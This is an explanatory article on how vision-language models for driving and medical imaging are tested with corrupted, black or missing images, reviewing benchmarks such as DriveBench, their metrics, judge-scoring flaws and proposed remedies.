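# How multimodal models for driving and medical imaging perform on corrupted images

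## What is tested when a driving or medical model is given damaged images?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers build VLMs into driving software to describe the road and suggest what the car should do, and medical researchers use them to answer questions about X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides. In both settings, images can be flawed or missing because water covers a lens, a camera fails during a drive, a patient moves during a scan, or a laboratory stains a tissue sample unevenly. To test the effect, researchers deliberately damage or remove images, ask the model the same questions and record how its answers change.

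Scores from such tests are easy to misread because the way a VLM is built allows it to answer a question about an image without using the image.

### From pixels to an answer

A VLM joins two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. MedGemma, a medical VLM that Google built on its general-purpose Gemma 3, is a convenient example because its design is public. Its encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and passes 256 image tokens to the language model, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), a comparison of the two models on disease classification. (OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 or GPT-4o encodes images, so outsiders cannot trace the same route there.)

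*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the intermediate steps for Gemma 3. The encoder divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a list of numbers for each patch. It then averages the lists of neighboring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 tokens that each cover 56 by 56 pixels. A learned matrix converts each token to the length the language model uses for words, which is 2,560 numbers in the MedGemma version. The image tokens and question tokens then form one sequence.

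Driving models use the same design with more cameras. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a vision-language-action model, a VLM extended to output a driving path or control commands as well as words. The model reduces a camera frame of 448 by 280 pixels to 160 tokens. The frames, the car's recent motion, a written line of reasoning and the planned path form a single sequence in which each part depends on everything before it.

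In symbols, the model assigns an answer $w$, made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the probability

$$p(w \mid I, q) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, I, q)$$

where $I$ stands for the image tokens, $q$ for the question and $w_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. This product has a value whatever $I$ contains. A black square still yields 256 tokens. If the tester leaves the image out, the question remains, and the language model continues from that. Unless training has made a refusal the likeliest continuation, an answer comes out.

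A model can often answer correctly without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that a question giving an object's camera and pixel position lets a model guess whether the object is turning. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that more than 15% of the items in existing image benchmarks can be answered correctly without the image. Models can also score well by repeating one answer if it is correct often enough. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models answered puzzles about block structures without the pictures. On one task all three answered 0 every time and scored 51%, and on another they answered 3 every time and scored 43%. When the researchers wrote a multiple-choice question whose correct option was always third, one model chose the third option every time and scored 100% without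 an image.

The useful quantity here is *image use*, the extent to which an answer depends on the content of the image. Giving a model an image does not guarantee that it will use it. The same 3D study trained a small network to read the exact number of blocks of each color from the image tokens that one model's language half receives. The small network got 65.0% of the objects right, while the full model got 3.0%. The images were clean and the information had reached the language model, but the language model mostly failed to use it to answer correctly.

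### Corruptions, artifacts and severity levels

A *corruption* is damage to an image that nobody designed to fool the model, such as noise, blur, fog or a failed camera. In an *adversarial attack*, someone searches for the small change to the pixels that most harms the model's performance. An *artifact* is a corruption that comes from acquiring or preparing a medical image, such as streaks around metal in a CT scan, ghost copies of the anatomy in an MRI scan or uneven stain on a pathology slide. A *severity level* is a step on a fixed scale of corruption strength.

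The method comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severity levels, to the photographs of a standard object-recognition test. They then scored networks on their average performance across these types and levels, whereas adversarial tests measure worst-case performance.

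Most of the damage in current tests is still synthetic. A program simulates fog by blending a layer of cloud-like noise over the frame, and a dead camera by replacing the frame with a black one. Synthetic damage is practical because it leaves the question and the correct answer unchanged, so testers can compare a model's scores on clean and damaged versions of the same images.

Severity is hard to compare across types of damage because a blur radius and a noise level have no common unit. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical models, defines severity using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares two images region by region on brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. Level 1 is an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 with the clean image, level 2 is 0.80 to 0.89, and so on down to 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. For each type of damage, a program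 searches for a setting that produces an SSIM in the target range. With blur, for example, it tries a stronger setting if the image is still too similar to the clean one and a weaker setting if it is not similar enough. The search has a cutoff because some types of damage never reach level 5.

This puts different corruptions on one scale of visible change, but not on one scale of difficulty. SSIM summarizes the whole picture, so a smear over one small nodule would hardly change it, even though the question may be only about that nodule. General-purpose tests show a similar mismatch between a corruption's severity level and its effect on the model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested VLMs on 133 combinations of corruption type and severity. Strong darkening lowered nine models' scores on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, by an average of 1.6 percentage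 points. The mildest setting of "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1.

### Conditions and measures

Studies in this field commonly compare a model's answers with a clean image, a corrupted image and no image. The last condition is the *no-image test*, and testers run it in different ways. Saxena and colleagues remove the image, while Xie and colleagues feed in a black one. The method can greatly affect the score. Xie and colleagues also tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned on driving questions. On questions about the movement of nearby objects, it scored 95.6% with clean frames, 64.9% when they set all the pixels to zero, and 90.7% when they set the encoder's output to zero instead. Neither zeroed version contained any visual information. A plausible explanation is that the encoder still produces output from a black frame, which can change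 the answer the model would otherwise give by default.

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. For $N$ questions with correct answers $y_i$ and model answers $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Balanced accuracy* computes this separately for each of the $K$ possible answers and then takes the plain average, so that a rare answer weighs as much as a common one:

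$$\text{BalAcc} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = k]$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of questions whose correct answer is $k$. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one class and 0% on the others, so its average over the $K$ classes is $1/K$, the level of chance.

The *absolute drop* is the loss in percentage points, and the *relative drop* expresses that loss as a share of the clean score:

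$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\Delta}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

A drop in percentage points can give quite a different impression from the same drop expressed as a share of the starting score. In the test by Cui and colleagues, one general-purpose model started at 67.0% and lost 36.1 points, which is 54% of its starting score. A "54% drop" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which measure it uses.

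Neither version takes account of what the model could have scored blind. Saxena and colleagues therefore add the no-image score to the calculation. They call the difference between clean and no-image accuracy the *visual gain*, and divide the drop by it:

$$\text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}, \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%$$

The drop in a model's score can be expressed as a percentage of its visual gain, the points that undamaged images add over having no images. At 100%, the corruption has wiped out everything that the image contributed. Results for Qwen3-VL-4B show why this is useful. Its worst drop on MMBench was 26.3 points out of a visual gain of 48.2, or about 55%. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with exam-style questions, its worst drop was only 7.4 points, but the images had added just 7.1, so the model did slightly worse with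 damaged images than with none.

Free-text answers can't be graded by simply matching them to an answer key, so testers usually use a *judge score*. A second language model receives the answer, the reference answer and often a grading rubric, and returns a grade, commonly out of 100, which the testers average over all questions. In Xie and colleagues' driving test, the rubric covers correctness, coherence and whether the explanation fits the final choice, so a well-written explanation can raise the score even when the tested model never received an image of the scene. Xie and colleagues also found that the same response got different grades when they changed the judge's instructions.

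All these figures are net, so if damage turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the drop is zero. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, a study of 13 VLMs, that mild corruption can even raise accuracy through unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. A model may also keep its answer but give it a lower probability, which accuracy does not measure.

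### What a small drop can mean

A small drop in performance on damaged images has at least three possible explanations. The model may be robust to the damage, it may not be using the image, or it may have performed no better than chance on undamaged images.

Suppose first that it does not use the image. DriveLM-nuScenes is a widely used set of questions about street scenes, and one group of them concerns what the car carrying the cameras will do next. In the validation set the correct answer involves going straight in 628 cases out of 799, or 78.6%, by the counts that Xie and colleagues give. That makes "going straight" the *majority answer*, the most frequent correct answer in the test. Treat the task, for simplicity, as a choice among four directions, and take a model that always says "going straight":

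| Condition | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.6% | 25% |
| Ruined images | 78.6% | 25% |
| No images | 78.6% | 25% |

The absolute drop is zero, and so is the relative drop. On accuracy alone this would be a good driving model with perfect resistance to fog, snow and camera failure. Balanced accuracy exposes it, since the model gets every "straight" case right and every other case wrong, and the average of 100, 0, 0 and 0 is 25. (The real labels use five steering directions, each paired with a speed. Over five directions the constant answer would fall to 20%.)

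Balancing the test set removes this trick, but a small drop in accuracy still doesn't show robustness if the model scores near chance on clean images. Xie and colleagues resampled the driving questions so that "going straight" dominated less, and gave them to GPT-4o with four answer options, where blind guessing gets about 25% right. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean frames and 24.0% with black ones, a difference of three answers on 200 questions. Fog could not have lowered the score much further, because the model was already at chance. The frames did contain usable information, since people got 69.5% right on a sample of the same questions. Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed a version of this problem in ordinary image classifiers in 2019, when they found that one network can lose less accuracy than another and still make more errors on the damaged images.

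The nine models that lost only 1.6 points to strong darkening on MMBench lost between 44 and 51 points when Saxena and colleagues removed the images. Their answers depended heavily on the images, and the darkened versions evidently kept most of the information the questions required. The small drop therefore indicates real robustness to strong darkening on MMBench.

A drop in score is hard to interpret without the clean score, the level of chance and the no-image score, preferably on a balanced test. Many published results from driving, radiology and pathology lack at least one of these, which limits how well they can separate the three explanations. Even a complete set of scores leaves some doubt about individual answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy because the output alone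 does not show what produced it. For example, a model that answers "going straight" for a black frame may give the same answer for a clear frame after using the lane markings.

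## How do models answer driving questions when the camera frames are degraded?

DriveBench (Xie et al., ICCV 2025), one of the first benchmarks built for this question, tested 12 vision-language models (VLMs) on questions about street scenes with clean, corrupted and black frames. Most models' average scores changed little under corruption, and some models scored about as well on black frames as on clean ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs often answer from general knowledge and hints in the question instead of from the images. The detailed results support this for some of the models but are weaker evidence about robustness, because even on clean frames few models scored much better than they would have by always giving the same answer.

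### How DriveBench is built

The scenes come from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with six cameras. The questions and reference answers come from DriveLM, a question set built on nuScenes. Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments from DriveLM's training data. Each moment has six images, and each image has one clean and 15 corrupted versions, for a total of 19,200 frames.

DriveBench has 20,498 question-answer pairs, but 19,237 of them form a separate set about the corruptions themselves, which GPT-4 helped to write. The main results rest on the other 1,261 questions, which Xie and colleagues divide among four tasks:

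| Task | Questions | Format | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | Half multiple choice, half open-ended | Is this object going ahead, turning left or turning right? Which objects in the scene matter? |
| Prediction | 61 | Open-ended | Which object should the car notice first, and what is it doing? |
| Planning | 600 | Open-ended | What actions are safe here? |
| Behavior | 200 | Multiple choice | How will the car carrying the cameras steer, and how fast will it go? |

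The 15 corruptions fall into five groups:

- weather and lighting: brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain
- external disturbances: water splashes and obstructions on the lens
- sensor failures: crashed cameras, lost frames and distorted color saturation
- motion: motion blur and zoom blur
- transmission errors: bit errors, a reduced color palette and heavy video compression

Programs generate all of the corruptions. To make the dark version, for example, a program lowers the brightness and adds the kind of noise a sensor produces in low light. Xie and colleagues publish one score per corruption type and don't break the scores down by severity.

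The 12 models are GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models with 4.2 to 72 billion parameters, and two models fine-tuned for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. All date from 2024 or earlier. By default, each model received camera images from a single moment. If the question concerned one view, the model received only that camera's image.

### Scores on clean, corrupted and black frames

Xie and colleagues relied mainly on a judge score out of 100, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Two of the strongest models behaved very differently:

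| Task | GPT-4o, clean | Corrupted | Black | Qwen2-VL-72B, clean | Corrupted | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Behavior | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 39.5 |

Corruption lowered GPT-4o's score by at most 1.4 points on any task. In the January 2025 preprint, Xie and colleagues reported that GPT-4o kept about 95% of its clean score on open-ended questions when it had no image. Based on the scores in the table, it kept 96% for prediction and 97% for planning. By contrast, Qwen2-VL-72B lost almost all of its prediction score on black frames, as did Phi-3.5 (45.1 to 4.9) and DriveLM-Agent (44.3 to 4.7).

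The "corrupted" columns average over 15 very different kinds of damage. Phi-3.5's average prediction score on corrupted frames was 38.2, a modest decline from 45.1 on clean frames, but it scored 52.2 in rain and 9.7 in the dark. Some of that variation may be noise, since there were only 61 prediction questions.

Accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions is easier to interpret because no judge scores the answers. "Going ahead" is the correct answer to half of them. The corrupted column below is the average of the accuracies that Xie and colleagues list for the 15 corruption types.

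| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "going ahead" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.7% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 44.1% | 34.5% |
| InternVL2 | 56.5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 47.4% | 19.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 48.6% | 17.5% |
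| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 55.7% | 23.5% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0% | 38.8% | 23.0% |
| Dolphins | 7.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |

In their supplement, Xie and colleagues write that most models lose no accuracy when images are corrupted or even missing. But in their own results for black frames, six of the 12 models lost at least 17 points. The accuracy table in the main paper lists only seven models and omits InternVL2 and Oryx, two of the four that lost more than 30 points.

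The two LLaVA-1.5 models are the clearest examples of models that did not use the image. They always answered "going ahead", so they scored exactly 50% under every condition.

The large falls in accuracy don't directly measure how much the clean frames had helped. Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, and always giving the most common answer would score 50%, so a model that only lost its visual information should score somewhere in that range. Qwen2-VL-72B fell 36.5 points to 23.5% on black frames. It may have declined to choose an option on many questions, or it may have switched to guessing turns. In either case, the black frames changed how the model responded, so the fall overstates what the clean frames had contributed. On clean frames, the model scored only 10 points, or 20 questions, above always giving the most common answer.

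### Guessing from camera names and coordinates

DriveBench's perception questions identify an object by camera and pixel position, such as "the object at (480, 520)" in the front camera. The position is a strong hint, because a vehicle near the middle of the front image is probably in the same lane as the camera car and going the same way. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B black frames, its guesses varied with the location given in the question. GPT-4o's explanations sometimes show the same reasoning. In one case, bit errors had destroyed the image of the object, but GPT-4o correctly answered that it was going ahead, explaining that it was slightly right of center and therefore aligned with the road.

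To measure how much the coordinates helped, Xie and colleagues removed them and drew a red box around the object instead. With black frames, which hide the box, Qwen2-VL-7B always answered "going ahead", and its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 50.0%. The coordinates alone had therefore raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and clean frames had added only another 2.5.

In the red-box version, corruption also removed the benefit of seeing the images. The clean score was 56.0%, 6 points above the fixed answer, but snow, zoom blur, bit errors and a reduced color palette each lowered accuracy to between 48.5% and 49.5%. With coordinates in the question, accuracy under the same four corruptions was between 54.5% and 60.0%. Xie and colleagues describe the red-box scores as largely unchanged, and the drops are small in absolute terms, at 13 to 15 questions out of 200. However, the clean images had added only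 12 correct answers. Scores in the standard test stayed stable partly because the question gave the coordinates as text, which image corruption doesn't affect.

Xie and colleagues also gave the model the two preceding frames, since turning is easier to see over time. Accuracy with coordinates rose from 59.0% to 61.0% on clean frames and fell from 56.5% to 51.5% on black ones. They take the 51.5% as a sign that the model still guesses. It does, but the gap between clean and black frames also grew from 2.5 points to 9.5, so the model may have seemed to ignore images partly because it was asked about motion with a still picture.

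### What the scoring concealed

Imbalanced answers in the original DriveLM questions hid how little a fine-tuned model had learned. DriveLM-Agent scored 95.6% on the original perception questions, where "going ahead" dominates, but 40.0% on DriveBench's more balanced selection. It scored this low even though Xie and colleagues drew the scenes from the training portion of the dataset they had used to fine-tune it. They found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, another driving dataset, where most of the labeled actions are stopping or driving forward.

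The GPT-3.5 judge's scores can also hide invented explanations, because the judge did not receive the image. It received only the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and, in some cases, a short description of the object. For multiple-choice questions, the rubric gives 50 points for the right option and 50 for the explanation, including 15 for awareness of conditions such as weather. When given no image, Qwen2-VL-72B explained one correct answer by citing the absence of "visible indicators of turning" and scored 75, the same as with the clean image.

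InternVL2 shows how far the judge could drift from accuracy. On black frames its perception accuracy fell from 56.5% to 23.5%, which should have cost about 16 points under the rubric. Its judge score on the same questions rose from 46.6 to 52.5. Either the judge gave the invented explanations very high marks or it did not apply the rubric. LLaVA-NeXT's score was wrong in the other direction. With 34.5% of its answers correct on black frames, it should have averaged at least 17 points, and it averaged 4.2. (People suffered from the rubric too. They answered 93.3% of the clean questions correctly but scored only 47.7 because they wrote no explanations.)

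Open-ended questions make it easier for a model to score well without seeing the scene. One planning question concerned a motorcycle behind and to the left of the car, and the correct answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the clean image, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign, advised stopping and got 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, advised slowing down or stopping, and got 77. Both answers were wrong, but the second was vaguer and sounded more prudent. Another answer's score dropped from 86 to 65 when Xie and colleagues showed the judge the question as well as the reference answer, and to 60 when they added a description of the object.

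Older driving benchmarks use word-overlap metrics. BLEU counts short word sequences that an answer shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. On planning questions in the preprint, DriveLM-Agent scored 53.1 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4o scored 6.5, although the judge scored GPT-4o higher, at 75.8 to 68.7. Fine-tuning had taught DriveLM-Agent the phrasing of the reference answers, while GPT-4o lost points for writing long answers. DriveLM-Agent still scored 46.8 on black frames, 88% of its score on clean images, because it could repeat the learned phrasing without using the image.

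### How much of the conclusion holds

Like GPT-4o, other models had little accuracy to lose on the behavior questions, where chance is about 25%. The seven models in the main accuracy table scored between 23.0% and 36.5% on clean frames. Qwen2-VL-72B scored lowest with images and improved to 36.5% without them. A stable score on degraded frames is also only weak evidence that a model ignored them, because it can look at a scene and still misjudge what the car will do.

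The way the questions were selected is a separate problem. In the preprint, Xie and colleagues explain that they removed questions needing several frames and favored ones GPT-4o could answer, because its success suggested that one frame contained enough information. They kept some questions it got wrong if people could find the answer. The ICCV version describes only the removal of cases that confused even people. Favoring questions GPT-4o got right makes it look better than its competitors. It should also raise GPT-4o's clean score relative to its other scores, which makes the absence of a drop, if anything, more striking. But GPT-4o may have guessed some of those answers from the coordinates, and keeping such questions would raise every model's score on black frames. It is unclear how much the selection matters, but the filter can't have been strict, because GPT-4o still got 41% of the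 perception questions wrong.

Some published numbers are also inconsistent. LLaVA-NeXT's clean behavior accuracy is 33.5% in the main table but 23.0% in the preprint's detailed table. Phi-3.5's behavior judge score under corruption averages 49.1 in the main table, but the 15 individual scores are all between 36 and 40. In the preprint's word-overlap results for prediction, the DriveLM-Agent row exactly repeats the model's perception accuracies. The perception figures discussed above don't have these problems.

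The ICCV version keeps the preprint's main scores and adds a check on a second dataset, BDD-OIA, where models predict driving actions. Xie and colleagues score this with F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added actions, and again report that performance under corruption stays close to the clean level. This holds for LLaVA-1.5, which scored 27.0 on clean frames and 25.8 to 28.5 on corrupted ones, but Phi-3.5 fell from 29.1 to 15.7 in snow and to 17.4 with a reduced color palette. Phi-3.5 scored 15.44 without images, so the snowy frames barely improved its score. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT also scored exactly 15.44 without images, which suggests that all three models gave the same default answer.

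DriveBench therefore gives good evidence that a stable score on questions like these does not show robustness. It also shows that a few models, LLaVA-1.5 above all, answered the perception questions without using the image. It does not establish the broader claim that VLMs do not base their driving answers on the camera images. Half the models reacted strongly to black frames, and Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model tested without coordinates, lost all the benefit it had gained from the images under several corruptions. Models could also often name the type of corruption when asked, so they were getting some information from the frames.

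### Accuracy and confidence in newer models

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five newer models. They chose models with at most about 10 billion parameters because a car has limited computing power and must respond quickly, so the study doesn't show how the largest current models perform. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general-purpose models. DriveFusionQA-4B is fine-tuned for driving questions, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that can also answer questions.

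The questions come from four datasets. DrivingVQA draws on French driving theory tests, NuScenes-QA-mini asks about the presence, number and state of objects, STRIDE-QA Bench asks for numerical estimates such as distances, and Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 questions about three-dimensional layout. Each image appears clean and with glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion, at a strength that a program picks at random for each image. Fog, for instance, replaces an image $I$ with

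$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + 255\,\alpha M$$

where $M$ is a smooth pattern of noise between 0 and 1, and the opacity $\alpha$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

On the theory-test questions, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On NuScenes-QA-mini the effects were larger:

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
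| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points under glare, which would be unlikely if the models ignored the frames. The exception was DriveFusionQA-4B, which did slightly better on every corrupted version than on the clean one. However, Mammen and colleagues didn't test the models without images, so it is unclear from their data whether scores on the theory questions stayed flat because the models are robust or because they can answer from general knowledge of traffic rules. Clean accuracy on STRIDE-QA Bench was only 9% to 18%, which leaves little room for a drop, and each answer on the 50-question set changes accuracy by 2 points.

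The study's main addition is *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Mammen and colleagues measure it with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, out of $N$. A model that is 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 50 points. On NuScenes-QA-mini, Qwen3.5-9B's error was 49.5 points on clean frames and 63.4 under glare. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, which suggests that its average confidence stayed at 92% or 93%. For a car, this steady confidence is arguably worse than the loss of accuracy, because a fallback system that steps in when the model's confidence drops would not have been triggered.

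Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a correct answer comes with less uncertainty than a wrong one, so 50% is chance. Mammen and colleagues compute uncertainty from the spread of the model's answer probabilities and from how much the most relevant image regions contribute to the answer. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's AUROC fell from 64.7% to 52.1% under glare, which made its uncertainty almost useless for identifying errors. DriveFusionQA-4B was the most robust model in the study by accuracy, which rose under the corruptions, but its AUROC fell under all four.

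The degradation here is also synthetic. Mammen and colleagues point to newer benchmarks with real bad weather, including AWDB for winter driving and ObsDriveBench for fog, rain, snow and low light.

### Repairing or enhancing the image

One possible remedy is to restore damaged frames before the model answers. Xie and colleagues tried this for specialist networks that detect objects in three dimensions. InternVL2 identified the type of corruption and picked one of six restoration networks, each trained for one type, and the detector then processed the restored frames. The detection score of BEVFormer, one of the two detectors, rose from 30.6 to 35.4 on average over the six corruptions, compared with 51.7 on clean frames. Most of that gain came from snow, where the score rose from 16.9 to 41.3. The score fell from 36.4 to 29.7 on frames with a reduced color palette, because no restoration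 network can recover colors that the corruption has erased. Xie and colleagues did not test whether restored frames improve a VLM's own answers.

Mammen and colleagues tested Visual Evidence Augmentation, a method that finds the image regions relevant to the question and emphasizes them. It finds these regions using the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of the image, and it needs no restoration network. With this method, Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy rose by 6.7 to 7.8 points on corrupted theory-test images and by 3.2 to 8.5 points on corrupted NuScenes-QA-mini images, but fell on STRIDE-QA Bench under every condition. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy fell on NuScenes-QA-mini under every condition.

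Most of these gains have little to do with corruption. Alpamayo-1.5 gained about as much on clean theory-test images (7.4 points) as on damaged ones, so the method helped with the task in general. Longer answers may also have helped, because Mammen and colleagues capped answers on this dataset at 512 tokens with the enhancement and 128 without it. The best evidence that the enhancement offsets corruption comes from Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA-mini, where it barely changed the clean score but recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points lost to glare. Calibration did not always improve with accuracy, and Alpamayo-1.5's got worse on the theory questions as its accuracy rose.

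Enhancement also added time, usually less than a second per question, but about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench. A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers about 14 meters in one second.

### Supplying the scene as text

Another approach is to give the model a written description of the scene. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that came fourth in a track of the RoboSense Challenge, a 2025 competition on driving questions. The system uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B without further training. In the first phase, adding five earlier frames and ten worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1%. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised it to 66.9%.

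In the second phase, which used corrupted images, Yu and colleagues added metadata from nuScenes. The prompt lists the annotated objects with their camera, pixel position, type, distance and state, such as a stopped car 28 meters away or a moving pedestrian at 10 meters. It also includes the speed and heading of the car carrying the cameras. The program draws three-dimensional boxes on the frames and adds an enlarged crop of the object in question. Yu and colleagues instruct the model to treat the listed objects as the only valid ones and to base its answer on them. They report 67.4% accuracy overall in this phase and 96% under severe corruption.

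The 96% result shows that a VLM can use accurate text when the picture is poor. It is weak evidence of how well the model reads damaged frames, because the prompt often contains the answer. If the question is whether a car is moving and the list describes that car as moving, the model doesn't need the image. In DriveBench, a pair of coordinates was enough to distort the results, and this prompt supplies far more information. The list also comes from the dataset's annotations, whereas a car on the road would have to produce its own from its sensors. If it used the same cameras, fog or a dirty lens would corrupt the list too. Lidar or radar could supply some of the list independently, but the accuracy of the answers would then depend on those sensors and the networks that interpret them.

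## What happens when whole camera views or frames are missing?

A dead camera removes all the visual evidence from one direction and leaves the other images intact, whereas fog and blur weaken the evidence across an entire image. If the rear camera fails, a question about the road ahead may be as easy as before, but the remaining images don't show the answer to a question about the car behind. A missing view is therefore a clear test of whether a model uses its images, provided the question depends on the missing camera.

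### Six cameras around the car

The cars that recorded nuScenes carry six cameras, facing front, front left, front right, rear, rear left and rear right. Neighboring images overlap at the edges, so a passing vehicle can appear in two at once. To count the vehicles around the car, a model has to recognize when the rear and rear left images show the same truck. *CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 6,000 questions, 1,750 of them from nuScenes, that require combining two to eight camera views, and reports low accuracy even for GPT-5.2. According to the paper, older question sets such as NuScenes-QA use six-camera recordings but tie each question to a single view.

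A *missing view* means a camera stays broken or blocked, and a *missing frame* means a single moment drops out of the recording. At 30 frames per second, a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour moves less than half a meter between frames, so software that keeps recent frames can use them to fill a short gap. It can't use them to replace the view from a camera that failed a minute ago.

A camera can also freeze and keep delivering an old image. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a test of robot arms with two cameras, compares this with losing the view completely. Old images lowered success more than missing ones for one model, OpenVLA-OFT, which normally completed 97.0% of its tasks. It completed 15.3% without the wrist camera and 10.9% when that camera's images were out of date. For the other camera, the figures were 43.2% and 37.2%.

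### Camera crash and frame loss in DriveBench

DriveBench tests both faults with separate conditions: "camera crash" replaces the images from particular cameras with black ones, and "frame lost" turns images black at random. Because Xie and colleagues supply only the relevant camera's image from a single moment, each multiple-choice perception question comes with either an intact image or a black one. The score therefore combines results on intact images with results on questions where the model has no visual information.

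| Perception accuracy | Clean | Camera crash | Frame lost | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 80.0% | 40.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 39.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2 | 56.5% | 50.5% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
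| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 56.5% |

If a share $b$ of the images is black, the expected accuracy is $(1-b)$ times the clean score plus $b$ times the all-black score. Solving for $b$ under camera crash gives values between 57% and 60% for Qwen2-VL-72B, Phi-3 and Oryx. Under frame loss, it gives about 84% for the first two. These estimates are rough, because InternVL2 lost much less accuracy under camera crash than the formula predicts. But a larger share of black images would explain why frame loss was more damaging than camera crash for most of the models whose scores changed, and for people, although Xie and colleagues tested people on only 15 scenes per condition. GPT-4o doesn't fit the formula, since it did worse with some images black than with all of them black.

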